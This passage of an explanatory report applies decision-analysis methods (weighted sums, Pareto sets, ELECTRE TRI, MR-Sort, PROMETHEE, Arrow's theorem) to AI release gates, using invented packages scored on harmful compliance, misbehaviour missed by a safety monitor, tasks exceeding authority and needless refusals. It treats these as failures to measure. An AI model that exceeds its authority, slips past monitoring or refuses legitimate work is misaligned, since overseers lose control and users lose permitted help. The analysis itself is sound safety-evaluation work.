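where $v_j(a)$ is the value of package $a$'s result on criterion $j$ and $w_j$ is the weight of that criterion. The value scale usually runs from 0 for the worst available result to 100 for the best, so higher is now better. On harmful compliance, A scores 0 and E scores 100. D's 4.8% scores 52.5 if every percentage point matters equally. If the developer thinks that going from 9% to 7% prevents more harm than going from 3% to 1%, the scale should be curved instead.

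The weights convert the separate scales into a common unit. Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, defined a value trade-off as how much one objective must gain to compensate for a loss on another. Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, describes weights as exchange rates. To set them, the developer compares specific improvements, or swings, such as reducing missed misbehaviour from 30% to 12% and reducing harmful compliance from 9% to 1%. The most valuable swing gets a weight of 100, and the others get weights in proportion. Morton argues against asking how important one criterion is relative to another, a question he considers meaningless even though people readily answer it.

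Suppose the developer gives the monitoring swing a weight of 100, the harmful compliance swing 60, and the other two 20 each. With straight-line scales, E scores highest. If the developer then removes C, the worst package on monitoring, the monitoring range halves from 12–30% to 12–21%, so the weight of that swing should fall to 50.

| Package | All five packages | C removed, monitoring weight still 100 | C removed, monitoring weight cut to 50 |
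|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60 | 47 |
| B | 69 | 63 | 59 |
| C | 32 | – | – |
| D | 55 | 36 | 40 |
| E | 74 | 49 | 65 |

A developer that treats weights as statements of importance would keep monitoring's weight at 100, since monitoring is as important as before. It would then choose B, and removing a package that nobody wanted would drop E to third place.

AI researchers already use explicit exchange rates. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) scores models by averaging a safety score and an over-refusal score with equal weights. For products such as coding assistants, it recommends a weight of 0.3 to 0.5 on safety. If both scores are failure rates, a weight of 0.3 means accepting up to 2.3 more successful attacks per hundred attempts in exchange for one fewer needless refusal per hundred harmless requests. Many developers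 would find that rate too generous to attackers, but they can dispute it because the weight is explicit.

### When it makes sense to add

An additive value function requires preferential independence, which roughly means that the developer can score a result on one criterion without knowing the results on the others. Morton gives the example of a house buyer who values extra space for parties, but only if the house is cheap enough to leave money for them. After an expensive purchase, the extra space only adds cleaning, so the buyer can't give space a fixed number of points.

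Interacting mitigations do not break this condition. *TRACE* (2026) tests a defence against jailbreaks that unfold over several messages. As the defence's strength increased on Llama-3.1-8B, successful attacks fell from 31.3% to 23.6%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose from 12.2% to 47.5%. On average, refusals rose by about 4.6 percentage points for each point the attack rate fell.

That is a fact about what the defence can achieve, but how many extra refusals a developer should accept to prevent one more attack is a value judgement. If that number is the same whatever the starting levels, it is legitimate to add refusals and attacks, with each attack weighted by that number. The sum favours the weaker setting if the number is one and the stronger setting if it is six.

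The 2009 manual illustrates the same distinction with cars. Smarter interiors usually come with higher prices, but a buyer can rate the interior without knowing the price. More recent UK guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, is stricter and calls for criteria with no causal relationship between them. That may help prevent double counting, but a weighted sum does not mathematically require it.

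Two criteria in the invented example do break the condition, for a different reason. A good monitor is more useful when there is more misbehaviour to catch. If the monitor misses real breaches of authority as often as staged misbehaviour, improving it by ten percentage points would prevent 3 undetected breaches per thousand tasks with A's model, but only 0.5 with E's. A weighted sum scores both improvements the same.

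Health economists multiply length of life by quality of life to get quality-adjusted life years, because extra years are worth more in good health. A developer could likewise multiply the breach rate by the miss rate to get the rate of undetected breaches, which is 0.36% of tasks for D and 0.11% for E. If this figure replaced the two original criteria, D would no longer be better than E on anything. But the monitor also has to catch kinds of misbehaviour that the authority tests don't cover, which is a reason to keep monitoring as a separate criterion.

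Even when the sum ranks packages correctly, the gap between two totals shows how much better one package is only under further assumptions about strength of preference. *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022) notes that some published analyses use additive functions without mentioning these assumptions.

### Why no weights make D the best

A developer that prefers D might hope to justify it with different weights. On straight-line scales, no non-negative weights will do. Let $w_1$ to $w_4$ be the weights on the four ratios in the first table, in column order, adding up to 1. For D to score at least as well as E,

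$$0.76\,w_1 + 0.70\,w_3 + 0.47\,w_4 \le 0.10\,w_2.$$

D's advantage on monitoring is so small that $w_2$ must be at least 0.82. But A's monitor is much better than D's. For D to score at least as well as A,

$$0.35\,w_2 + 0.63\,w_4 \le 0.84\,w_1 + 0.55\,w_3.$$

If $w_2$ is at least 0.82, the left side is at least 0.28 and the right side is at most 0.15, so A ranks above D.

There is also a more intuitive proof. Serving A to 30% of users and E to the other 70% would give averages of 3.4% harmful compliance, 18.3% missed misbehaviour, 1.25% exceeded authority and 2.7% of legitimate work refused or stopped. These are all better than D's results, so the blend beats D whatever the weights. The blend's score is an average of A's and E's scores, so at least one of them must beat D too.

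However, no single available package dominates D. One package dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The packages that no other available package dominates form the Pareto set, which includes D.

*A tutorial on multiobjective optimization* (Emmerich and Deutz, 2018) explains why a weighted sum can miss such a package. With two criteria, each package is a point on a graph, with the best results at the bottom left. Minimising a weighted sum is like sliding a straight ruler up from that corner until it touches a point, with the weights setting the ruler's slope. If the Pareto set bulges towards the corner, the ruler touches every point in it first at some slope. But if the set has a dent, the ruler always touches a point on one side or the other before it reaches any point inside. The points inside the dent, including D, are called unsupported.

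Such points are common. Hsiao, Xu and colleagues (2015) proved in *Multi-criteria Similarity-based Anomaly Detection using Pareto Depth Analysis* that in large random samples with $d$ criteria, weighted sums miss on average at least $(d-1)/(4d-2)$ of the Pareto set, which is 21% for four criteria.

D could still be a good choice, because the straight-line scales may be wrong. If harm jumps at the 20% monitoring limit, the value scale should drop sharply there. In the equal-weight sum, D would win if exceeding 20% carried a penalty of more than 1.83, nearly as much as E's entire score. A developer that prefers D therefore has to argue that harm jumps near a limit. Arguing only that monitoring is very important would support choosing A instead.

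### How little dominance removes

E dominates C, with better results on all four criteria, so the developer can discard C without choosing any weights. That still leaves A, B, D and E. The equal-weight sum ranked C second, ahead of A, B and D, even though E beats C under any positive weights.

Dominance removes fewer packages as criteria are added, because a package needs only one good result to survive. Hsiao and colleagues give a formula for the expected size of the Pareto set when options have independent random results on every criterion. An equivalent version adds one criterion at a time. If $K(n,d)$ is the expected number of undominated options among $n$ options with $d$ criteria, then

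$$K(n,1) = 1, \qquad K(n,d) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{K(k,\,d-1)}{k}.$$

For five options and two criteria, this is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5, or about 2.3. It rises to 3.3 with three criteria, 4.1 with four, and 4.96 with nine, the number that CrossRiskEval uses. *Pareto points in growing dimensions* (2026) shows that the number of dominated options stays limited as more options are added, even if the number of criteria grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of options, at the right rate.

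A developer can also game a gate by adding criteria. If C answers faster than E, adding speed as a criterion puts C back in the Pareto set.

Real models are not random, though. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured how often open-weight language models refused harmless prompts and how often they gave unsafe answers to toxic ones. On OR-Bench, a set of prompts near the border between harmless and toxic, only two of the 22 models in the results were undominated. Qwen-2.5-32B refused 0.17% of harmless prompts and gave no unsafe answers. Mistral-7B refused 0.04% but gave unsafe answers to 13.8% of toxic prompts. Few developers would accept that many unsafe answers to avoid about one refusal per 800 harmless prompts.

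Adding the same two measures from a second benchmark, ToxiGen, brings the Pareto set to five models, and adding a third, XSTest, brings it to six. For 22 random options, Hsiao and colleagues' formula predicts sets of 3.7, 11.7 and 17.8 with two, four and six measures. The real sets are smaller, probably because a well-trained model tends to do well on several tests. Dominance may therefore remove more real packages than the formula suggests.

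Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation (−0.032) between refusing harmless prompts and answering toxic ones unsafely, and concluded that the two failures are effectively independent. That result depends heavily on one model, Airavata-7B, which refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to 11.7% of toxic ones. Among the other 21 models, the correlation on OR-Bench is about −0.38, close to the −0.39 that Deniz and colleagues found between jailbreak resistance and avoiding needless refusals. With only 21 models, the −0.38 could also be due to chance.

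The Pareto set may also depend on which judge grades the answers. Two AI judges agreed closely on refusals (correlation 0.990) but much less on unsafe answers (0.356).

### Choosing within the Pareto set

Some researchers rank one option above another only when it dominates. In *Partial Rankings of Optimizers*, Rodemann and Blocher (2024) compared training algorithms on speed and performance, and left two algorithms unranked if each was better on one measure. A developer that can release only one package has to choose even when neither dominates, and it can do so in several ways without a weighted sum.

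The epsilon-constraint method minimises one criterion while keeping the others within limits. In the example, the developer might minimise harmful compliance among packages that meet the other three limits. Only D meets them, so the method selects D, which no weighted sum could select. If the developer loosens the monitoring limit to 21%, the method selects E. Unlike the all-limits rule, this method counts improvement beyond a limit on one criterion, but the result still depends on exactly where the other limits are.

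Under lexicographic priority, the developer ranks the criteria and considers the second only if packages tie on the first. If monitoring comes first, the developer chooses A because its miss rate is 12% and B's is 14%, even though B complies with a third as many harmful requests. Measured rates rarely tie exactly, so the second criterion almost never affects the choice.

Counting small differences as ties can make the developer's comparisons circular. Suppose miss rates within eight points of each other count as tied, and harmful compliance breaks ties. B then beats A, and E beats B, but A beats E because its miss rate is nine points lower. The developer can avoid the circle by first keeping every package within eight points of the lowest miss rate, then choosing the one with the lowest harmful compliance, which is B.

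The Chebyshev method picks the package whose worst shortfall from a target is smallest:

$$\min_a\; \max_j\; \lambda_j\,\lvert x_j(a) - z_j\rvert.$$

Here $x_j(a)$ is the package's result on criterion $j$, $z_j$ is the target and $\lambda_j$ is a weight. Unlike a weighted sum, this method can select any package in the Pareto set, including D, if the weights are suitable. If every target is zero and each weight is one divided by that criterion's limit, the distance is the largest ratio of result to limit, which also decides the all-limits rule. D then has the smaller distance, 0.97 to 1.05. If the target is instead the best available result on each criterion, E has the smaller distance, 0.45 to D's 0.76.

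Checking the worst score catches a severe failure that an average could hide. In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) had AI judges score models' reasoning and answers for violations of twenty safety principles, from 1 to 5, with 5 the worst. An answer that scores 5 on one principle and 1 on the other nineteen averages only 1.2. They also recorded the maximum score, and counted an answer as unsafe if that maximum was 4 or higher.

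Hypervolume measures how much of the space of possible results a package dominates, up to a reference point that marks the worst results worth counting. For a single package, it is the product of the margins between its results and the reference point. If the reference point is set at the four limits, E has no volume because it exceeds one of them, and D has the largest volume, though it is tiny. If the reference point is set at twice each limit, E's volume is nearly four times D's. Optimisation researchers mostly use hypervolume to score whole sets of options. A developer could use it to check whether a new training method has improved the range of available packages, but it is less suitable for deciding which package to release.

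### No worse than the previous model

A developer could also require each new package to be no worse on any criterion than the one already in use. This no-regression rule needs no weights and no agreement on what risk is acceptable, and it keeps every measured risk from increasing between releases. It is also easy to argue that a new package should not expose people to more of any danger than the one they already live with.

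But the old package may be a poor standard. If the developer has already released A, the rule blocks all four alternatives because each has a worse monitor. A stays in use although it breaks two limits and complies with nine times as many harmful requests as E. The 2009 manual advises analysts to assess the status quo like any other option, which the no-regression rule does not do.

The rule can also approve bad packages. If C is the current package, a version that misses 29% of misbehaviour instead of 30% passes, provided nothing else gets worse. The outcome also depends on the starting package, since a developer may move to E from C but not from D.

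Blocking E because it is two points worse than D on monitoring gives up large gains on the other three criteria. If applied strictly, the rule would also have blocked GPT-6 Astra, whose reported Pareto improvement covered only two criteria.

Measurement error makes the rule even stricter. If a new package is exactly as safe as the old one on four independently measured criteria, it has about a one in 16 chance of measuring no worse on all four. A tolerance would help. *Multi-Criteria Inverse Robustness in Radiotherapy Planning Using Semidefinite Programming*, for example, defines a version of Pareto optimality in which an option is ruled out only if another beats it by a set margin on every criterion. But if each release may be one point worse than the last, after ten releases the package could be ten points worse than the original. The developer can prevent this by comparing every release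 with a fixed baseline.

### Should catastrophic harm have a price?

Supporters of explicit exchange rates can point out that every choice implies one. A developer that picks D over E has decided that two points of monitoring are worth more than everything it gives up on the other three criteria. If it writes its rates down, outsiders can challenge them and check whether it applies the same ones to the next release. It should write them down before testing, because A, B and E can each win under some set of weights, and a developer that has seen the results can choose weights that favour the option it prefers.

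People may not need to agree on exact rates either. E ranks first in the equal-weight sum, and it stays first until monitoring has about two-thirds of the total weight, provided the other three criteria split the rest equally. Two teams would both choose E even if one gave monitoring 20% of the weight and the other gave it 60%.

The main objection is that some harms should not be offset by gains elsewhere. A package that complied with 10% of harmful requests and was perfect on everything else would score 2.00 in the equal-weight sum, the same as E. If those requests were for help with biological weapons, no amount of convenience for novelists should make up for it. A higher weight on harmful compliance increases the gain needed to offset it but still allows the offset.

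A developer that refused all trade-offs and always put catastrophic risk first would never release anything, because even a tiny reduction in that risk would outweigh every other consideration. The UK manual accepts that trade-offs may be wrong where ethical issues are central, but warns that methods without them are generally poor at distinguishing between real options.

A compromise is to set a minimum standard first and apply weights only to the packages that meet it. Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* also describes this approach. The developer has to be selective about which criteria get a minimum standard. If all four limits in the example are minimum standards, only D is left, so the weights don't affect the choice. If only harmful compliance has one, B, C, D and E remain, and E ranks first on the equal-weight sum.

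Minimum standards cannot settle a conflict between two catastrophic risks. Suppose that every available way of reducing a model's bioweapons risk also makes its misbehaviour harder to detect, and no package of mitigations meets both standards. To release anything, the developer has to accept more of one risk in exchange for less of the other. An exchange rate is easier to defend here than between bioweapons risk and inconvenience, because the developer can express both catastrophic risks in the same unit, such as expected deaths, though these numbers are hard to estimate.

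## Outranking: broad support with a veto

Outranking falls between a weighted sum, where a large enough gain makes up for any loss, and the all-limits rule, where no gain can. One option outranks another if it is at least as good on enough criteria and not much worse on any. A good result can then make up for a slightly bad one, but not for a terrible one.

Bernard Roy and his colleagues at SEMA, a consultancy, proposed the first outranking method in the mid-1960s, as Figueira, Mousseau and Roy (2016) recount in *ELECTRE Methods*. The team was helping firms choose new activities and had run into problems with a weighted sum. Roy published the method in 1968 as ELECTRE, a French acronym for "elimination and choice translating reality".

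Outranking suits release gates because it separates near misses, such as package E's on monitoring, from serious failures, such as package C's. It can also treat small differences as ties, which makes sense when the measurements are imprecise.

### Comparing a package with the limits

Most outranking methods compare options with each other. ELECTRE TRI (1992) instead compares each option with a boundary profile, an imaginary option on the border between two categories. For a release gate, the categories are pass and fail, and the boundary can be a package exactly at all four limits. A real package passes if it outranks the boundary.

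Each criterion has three thresholds. Up to the indifference threshold, an excess over the limit is negligible. From the preference threshold, the package is clearly worse than the boundary. At the veto threshold it is so much worse that nothing else can compensate. Suppose the developer sets these at 5%, 20% and 40% above each limit:

| Criterion | Limit | Indifference | Preference | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
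| Harmful requests complied with | 5 | 5.25 | 6 | 7 |
| Staged misbehaviour missed | 20 | 21 | 24 | 28 |
| Tasks exceeding authority | 2 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Legitimate work refused or stopped | 6 | 6.3 | 7.2 | 8.4 |

The developer first calculates how strongly each criterion supports the package. This partial concordance is 1 up to the indifference threshold, then falls linearly to 0 at the preference threshold and stays there. For example, a monitor that misses 22.5% of misbehaviour gets 0.5. The overall concordance, $C$, is the weighted average of the four values, with equal weights here.

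The next step measures objections. A criterion's discordance, $d_i$, is 0 up to the preference threshold and rises in a straight line to 1 at the veto threshold, so a monitor that misses 26% gets 0.5. Bouyssou, Marchant and Pirlot (2020), in *A theoretical look at Electre Tri-nB and related sorting models*, give the formula that combines support and objections into a credibility:

$$\sigma = C \prod_{i:\, d_i > C} \frac{1 - d_i}{1 - C}.$$

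An objection counts only if its discordance $d_i$ exceeds the overall support $C$. A single discordance of 1 reduces the credibility to zero. The package passes if its credibility reaches a cutting level, which the developer sets here at 0.75.

| Package | Overall concordance | Largest discordance | Credibility | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | Fail |
| B | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | Fail |
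| C | 0.75 | 1 | 0 | Fail |
| D | 1 | 0 | 1 | Pass |
| E | 1 | 0 | 1 | Pass |

E passes because its 21% miss rate is just within the indifference threshold. C has enough support from the other three criteria, but its monitor misses 30%, above the 28% veto threshold.

These results use the pessimistic version of ELECTRE TRI. In the optimistic version, a package passes unless the boundary is strictly better, which requires the boundary to outrank the package. With the same thresholds, all five packages would pass. Even A would, because its monitor is so much better than the boundary's that it vetoes the claim that the boundary is at least as good as A. A developer that reports using ELECTRE TRI therefore also has to say which version it used.

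### How a 20% limit lets 27% through

Suppose a package is within the other three limits and its monitor gradually gets worse. As the miss rate rises from 21% to 24%, support from the monitoring criterion falls to zero, which lowers $C$ from 1 to 0.75, still enough to pass. Beyond 24% the discordance grows, but has no effect until it exceeds 0.75, at a miss rate of 27%. The credibility then drops quickly and reaches zero at 28%.

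So the package passes with up to 27% missed misbehaviour, although the stated limit is 20%. By the same calculation, a package could pass while complying with 6.75% of harmful requests, exceeding its authority in 2.7% of tasks, or refusing or stopping 8.1% of legitimate work. Only one criterion at a time can go that far, but the others can also exceed their limits. For example, a package would break all four limits and still pass if it complied with 5.25% of harmful requests, missed 27% of misbehaviour, exceeded its authority in 2.1% of tasks, and refused or stopped 6.3% of legitimate work.

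Raising the cutting level slightly removes much of this slack. At 0.76, three criteria are no longer enough without some support from the fourth, and the highest miss rate that can pass falls from 27% to 23.9%. With a cutting level of 1 and indifference thresholds of zero, every criterion has to support the package fully. This is the same as the all-limits rule, so E fails.

The developer can also make one limit hard and leave the others flexible. If it sets all three monitoring thresholds to zero, any miss rate above 20% triggers the veto. E fails under this rule too, but a package that complied with 5.5% of harmful requests could still pass if it met the other limits.

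Another option is to keep the thresholds and move the boundary. Ersek Uyanık (2023) points out in *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model* that the performance a package actually needs is the boundary value adjusted by the indifference threshold, so a developer could account for that threshold when setting the boundary. In the example, with a monitoring boundary of 14.8%, a package fully supported by the other three criteria could pass with a miss rate of up to 20%. D would pass and E would fail.

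Moving the boundary also helps with measurement error. The indifference threshold always favours the package, because it allows some results above the limit and never counts uncertainty against results below it. For monitoring, the threshold is one percentage point, which is only half the standard error of a test with 400 staged cases. Widening it would cover more of the noise but also let worse monitors pass. Comparing upper confidence bounds with the boundary, as under the all-limits rule, would make the gate stricter instead.

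### Majority-rule sorting

Majority-rule sorting, or MR-Sort, is a much simpler relative of ELECTRE TRI. Each criterion either supports the package or does not, and the basic version has no veto. With weights $w_i$ that add up to 1 and a cutting level $\lambda$, the package passes if

$$\sum_{i:\, x_i \le L_i} w_i \ge \lambda.$$

With equal weights and a cutting level of 0.75, a package must meet at least three of the four limits. Packages C, D and E pass, but C would still pass if its monitor missed everything. A gate for dangerous systems would need a veto, such as rejecting any package with a miss rate above 28%. If the cutting level is 1 and every weight is positive, a package must meet every limit, so the all-limits rule is a special case of MR-Sort.

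A developer can also list which sets of criteria are sufficient instead of assigning weights. Bouyssou and Marchant (2005) call this the noncompensatory sorting model in *An axiomatic approach to noncompensatory sorting methods in MCDM, I*. MR-Sort is the special case in which weights and a cutting level can reproduce the list.

Weights can't always reproduce which sets of criteria are sufficient. In an example from Ersek Uyanık, criteria 1 and 2 together are sufficient, and so are 3 and 4, but no other pair is. For weights to reproduce this, $w_1 + w_2$ and $w_3 + w_4$ must each be at least $\lambda$, so all four weights add up to at least $2\lambda$. But $w_1 + w_3$ and $w_2 + w_4$ must each be below $\lambda$, so the same four weights add up to less than $2\lambda$, which is a contradiction.

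Bouyssou and Marchant proved that a way of dividing options into acceptable and unacceptable fits their model exactly when it satisfies two axioms. The first is called linearity. Suppose two packages are acceptable, one with a miss rate of 12% and the other with 30%. If they swap miss rates and nothing else changes, at least one must remain acceptable. Otherwise 12% would be better than 30% in one package and worse in the other. Few developers would object to this axiom for the four criteria in the example.

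The second axiom, 2-gradedness, is more demanding. Together with linearity, it means each criterion has at most two grades that matter, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. A developer might accept a miss rate of 25% from a model that almost never exceeds its authority but insist on 15% from other models. This developer uses three grades for monitoring, so the outranking model does not fit.

A gate with more than one boundary can accommodate this policy. Bouyssou, Marchant and Pirlot worked through a case with two boundaries and three criteria, each scored from 0 to 10 in half points. The thresholds and credibility formula were equivalent to a list of 12 combinations of minimum scores. An option is acceptable if it meets every minimum in at least one combination.

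In the invented example, the developer could keep the limits on harmful compliance and refused work, and offer two ways to meet the remaining limits. The first would allow a miss rate of at most 20% and let a package exceed its authority in at most 2% of tasks. The second would set those limits at 25% and 0.5%. D would pass the first way and E the second, while A, B and C would still fail. An outsider could check this gate almost as easily as the all-limits rule, and nobody would have to explain a credibility formula.

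### Why ranking packages is different

PROMETHEE, another family of outranking methods, dates from the early 1980s. PROMETHEE II compares every pair of options and ranks them all. Let $\pi(a,b)$ be the total weight of the criteria on which $a$ is preferred to $b$, with partial credit for small differences if the analyst wants it. With $n$ options, the net flow of $a$ is

$$\phi(a) = \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{b \ne a} \left[\pi(a,b) - \pi(b,a)\right].$$

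The option with the highest net flow ranks first. *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings* (2026) uses this method, among others, to rank models that turn text into numbers for tasks such as search.

The ranking of two packages can depend on what else is on the list. Suppose the four criteria have equal weights, any difference counts as a full preference, and the developer ranks the packages before and after E becomes available.

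| Package | Net flow without E | Net flow with E |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | −0.125 |
| C | 0.167 | −0.125 |
| D | −0.167 | −0.25 |
| E | – | 0.5 |

Adding E moves A above C in the ranking, although neither has changed. A and C tie when compared directly, since each is better on two criteria. Without E, C ranks higher because it beats D on three of the four criteria, while A only ties with D. Adding E puts A ahead because E beats C on all four criteria but only ties with A.

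This is called rank reversal, and Arrow's independence condition rules it out. ELECTRE methods that rank options against each other can have the same problem. In a release decision, rank reversal would let a developer raise its favourite package's ranking by adding a carefully chosen alternative that it never intended to release.

Like the all-limits rule, ELECTRE TRI and MR-Sort avoid rank reversal because they compare each package only with a fixed boundary. Sorting also shows whether a package is acceptable. Bouyssou and Marchant observe that the best available option may still be undesirable, and that a ranking does not reveal this. A ranking can also undervalue a good option. D comes last in both columns, although it is the only package that meets every limit, because the net flows do not use the limits.

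Sorting has the opposite weakness, since it does not choose between packages that pass. D and E both have a credibility of 1, so the developer needs some other reason to prefer one of them.

### Uses on AI systems

No published release gate for an AI model appears to use ELECTRE TRI or MR-Sort. The closest application is in *Enhanced ELECTRE III method with interval-valued hesitant fuzzy linguistic sets* (Tamtam and Tourabi, 2026), which ranks AI projects at the logistics company DHL. ELECTRE III uses the same kinds of threshold as ELECTRE TRI but compares options with each other.

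Eighteen people took part, two of them senior decision-makers. Four teams judged four projects on eight criteria, including cybersecurity, explainability and compliance with regulations. They used ratings from "very low" to "very high" and could give two ratings if they couldn't decide between them. Tamtam and Tourabi converted the ratings to numbers between 0 and 1.

Predictive delivery optimisation was one of the two top-ranked projects. It scored lowest of the four projects on cybersecurity (0.71), explainability (0.62) and integration with older systems (0.50), but highest on four other criteria. The ranking stayed the same when Tamtam and Tourabi changed the thresholds by up to 10% in either direction.

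That result is less reassuring than it sounds, because no veto ever took effect. The largest gap between any two projects on any criterion was 0.21 and the smallest veto threshold was 0.55, so changing the veto thresholds by a tenth could not have made a difference. The veto is the part of a safety gate that most needs testing, so a sensitivity analysis should include options with gaps close to the veto threshold.

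Some recent proposals for AI release gates use vetoes without the rest of the outranking method. The *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) is designed for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. It has a fixed list of critical failures, such as leaking personal information, and any one of them blocks release, even if the measurement for that failure is set to "observe only". The gate also never approves a release automatically when evidence is missing.

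*Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) combines scores for different aspects of an agent's readiness in a weighted geometric mean, so a low score reduces the total more than it would in an ordinary average. If the agent breaks a blocking rule, the total is capped below the level needed for release. Strong results can still partly offset weak ones, but they cannot raise the total above the cap.

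In *Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment*, Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues (2023) suggested a different kind of method, the Choquet integral, which extends the weighted sum to allow for interactions between criteria. They worked on Confiance.ai, a programme that develops ways to assess AI for safety-critical industries, and were still working on how to combine the criteria.

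### Are the parameters arbitrary?

With four criteria and two categories, ELECTRE TRI needs 21 numbers: four boundary values, four weights, twelve thresholds and a cutting level. The all-limits rule needs only the four limits. Ersek Uyanık warns that decision-makers who do not understand the technical details may give arbitrary values when asked for these numbers directly. A weight, for instance, has a different meaning in ELECTRE than in a weighted sum.

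Analysts often default to round percentages. *Graph-Theoretic Measures for Interpretable Multicriteria Decision Making in Emergency Department Layout Optimization* (2025) used an indifference threshold of at most 15%, a preference threshold of 30% and a veto threshold of 50% for every criterion. The 5%, 20% and 40% in the example have no stronger basis. With the study's percentages, the invented gate would give the same five verdicts, but the highest miss rate that could pass would be 29%.

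One reply is to check whether the arbitrary choices affect the verdicts. In robustness analysis, the analyst considers every set of parameters that fits what the decision-maker has said, and accepts a verdict only if every such set produces it. For the five packages, with the original thresholds, every verdict stays the same for any positive weights and any cutting level from 0.5 to 1. This is because D and E have full support from all four criteria, while A, B and C are each vetoed.

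The veto threshold does affect the result. If the developer set it at 60% above each limit instead of 40%, C would pass with a monitor that misses 30% of misbehaviour. At least for these packages, the developer can therefore stop arguing about weights and concentrate on how bad a monitor would have to be to rule out release.

Robustness analysis doesn't always work this well. Ersek Uyanık notes that its conclusions are likely to be weak when there is little information and the model has many parameters. A common alternative is to draw parameter sets at random and report how often each option lands in each category. But these frequencies depend on the distribution the analyst draws from, which the analyst also has to justify.

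The other reply is to infer the parameters from past decisions. An analyst collects options that people have judged acceptable or unacceptable, and a computer searches for parameters that reproduce those judgements. According to Ersek Uyanık, researchers have done this with MR-Sort to predict a score that grades patients' health before surgery.

Hospitals assess many patients, whereas an AI developer makes only a few major releases a year. Many different settings would fit so few decisions, just as many fit the two decisions on Astra. Researchers are still studying how to learn from small samples, for example in *On the choice of loss function in preference disaggregation* (2026).

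Past decisions may also have been wrong. *An efficient SAT formulation for learning multiple criteria non-compensatory sorting rules* (2017) assumes that the examples contain no errors. If a developer released some models too early because of competition, a gate inferred from those decisions would set the safety standard too low.

Ersek Uyanık proposes asking about invented options instead. The analyst describes a package that does very well on some criteria and badly on the rest, and asks whether it would be acceptable. With four criteria there are only 16 such packages, and each answer can settle several others. For example, if good results on two criteria are enough, good results on those two and a third are also enough.

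The developer never has to state a weight, and some answers rule out many sets of criteria at once. If its safety team would refuse to release a package that was excellent on everything except monitoring, then no set of criteria without monitoring can be sufficient, so the monitoring limit is a hard one.

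## What the impossibility theorems rule out

Every rule so far has produced an awkward result, such as rejecting package E over a single percentage point or reordering two packages when somebody adds a third. A theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951 limits how far a cleverer rule can avoid such problems. Arrow was studying how a society could combine its members' preferences, but the proof works equally well with criteria in place of people. Arrow's theorem concerns how to compare options, while the theorem on helpfulness and harmlessness concerns what public advice can achieve.

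### Arrow's theorem with criteria as voters

Suppose each criterion ranks the packages from best to worst, and a rule turns those rankings into one overall ranking. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives five conditions that such a rule might have to meet:

1. **Unrestricted domain.** The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
2. **Ordering.** The result is always a complete ranking, perhaps with ties, and never goes round in a circle.
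3. **Pareto condition.** A package that ranks above another on every criterion also ranks above it overall.
4. **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The overall order of two packages depends only on how each criterion orders those two.
5. **Non-dictatorship.** No single criterion always decides the overall order whenever it ranks one package above another.

Arrow proved that with three or more packages, no rule meets all five.

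Majority voting, which ranks one package above another if it is better on most criteria, does not guarantee a consistent ordering. Suppose the developer compares packages A, B and C on three of the four criteria, after improving C so that it refuses or stops only 1% of legitimate work instead of 5%.

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests complied with | B (3) | C (4) | A (9) |
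| Staged misbehaviour missed | A (12) | B (14) | C (30) |
| Legitimate work refused or stopped | C (1) | A (2) | B (9) |

Package A beats package B on two of three criteria, B beats package C on two, and C beats A on two. Whichever package the developer picks, another beats it on most criteria.

Real models produce such cycles too. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) compared three language models on a test of formal logic. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length of output, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and length. The paper also reports cycles in 51 of the same benchmark's 57 subjects.

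The table also shows how other rules let one criterion override the other two. A rule that ranks one package above another whenever it is better on both monitoring and harmful compliance must rank B above C. If it also ranks A above C, monitoring has overridden the other two criteria, since C is better than A on both. If it does not rank A above C, then A must rank below B, and harmful compliance has overridden the other two.

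If a group of criteria decides the order of two packages in one case, then by independence it does so whenever each criterion ranks those two packages as it did in that case. A further step shows that the group decides the order of every pair of packages. The full proof starts with the group of all criteria, which can decide the order under the Pareto condition, and repeats the argument on smaller and smaller groups until one criterion is a dictator.

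The rules in earlier sections get round the theorem in different ways.

| Rule | How it gets round the theorem |
|---|---|
| Lexicographic priority | The first criterion is a dictator |
| PROMETHEE II | It breaks independence |
| Dominance | It leaves most pairs unranked |
| Weighted sum | It uses the size of differences, not just rankings |
| All-limits rule | It compares each package with fixed limits |

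### Does the theorem apply to engineering?

Arrow applied this framework to industrial decisions in a 1986 book with Hervé Raynaud. Ten years later, George Hazelrigg argued that the theorem also affects engineering design, where designers may have to choose between car bodies that differ in weight, strength and cost.

Scott and Antonsson (1999), in *Arrow's Theorem and Engineering Design Decision Making*, replied that the theorem has "only indirect application" to engineering design. Engineers measure most things on external scales, and they nearly always want less of a quantity, more of it, or a value close to a target. Scott and Antonsson thought this gave engineering criteria a regular structure that voters' preferences often lack. They also pointed out that designs must satisfy constraints, such as the stress at which a part breaks.

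Gaertner (2018), in *Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem*, answers the first argument with a counterexample. Four designs differ in weight, power-to-weight ratio and cost. They can be ranked sensibly on each criterion, but majority comparisons among three of them form a cycle. The table of A, B and C shows the same problem more simply, since lower is better on all three criteria.

Maarten Franssen argued in 2005 that Arrow's theorem applies fully, both to one engineer with several criteria and to a team whose members disagree. He noted that voters in an election normally count equally, while criteria do not. Gaertner suggests counting an important criterion more than once. The theorem still applies when weights are unequal, because none of Arrow's five conditions requires equal treatment.

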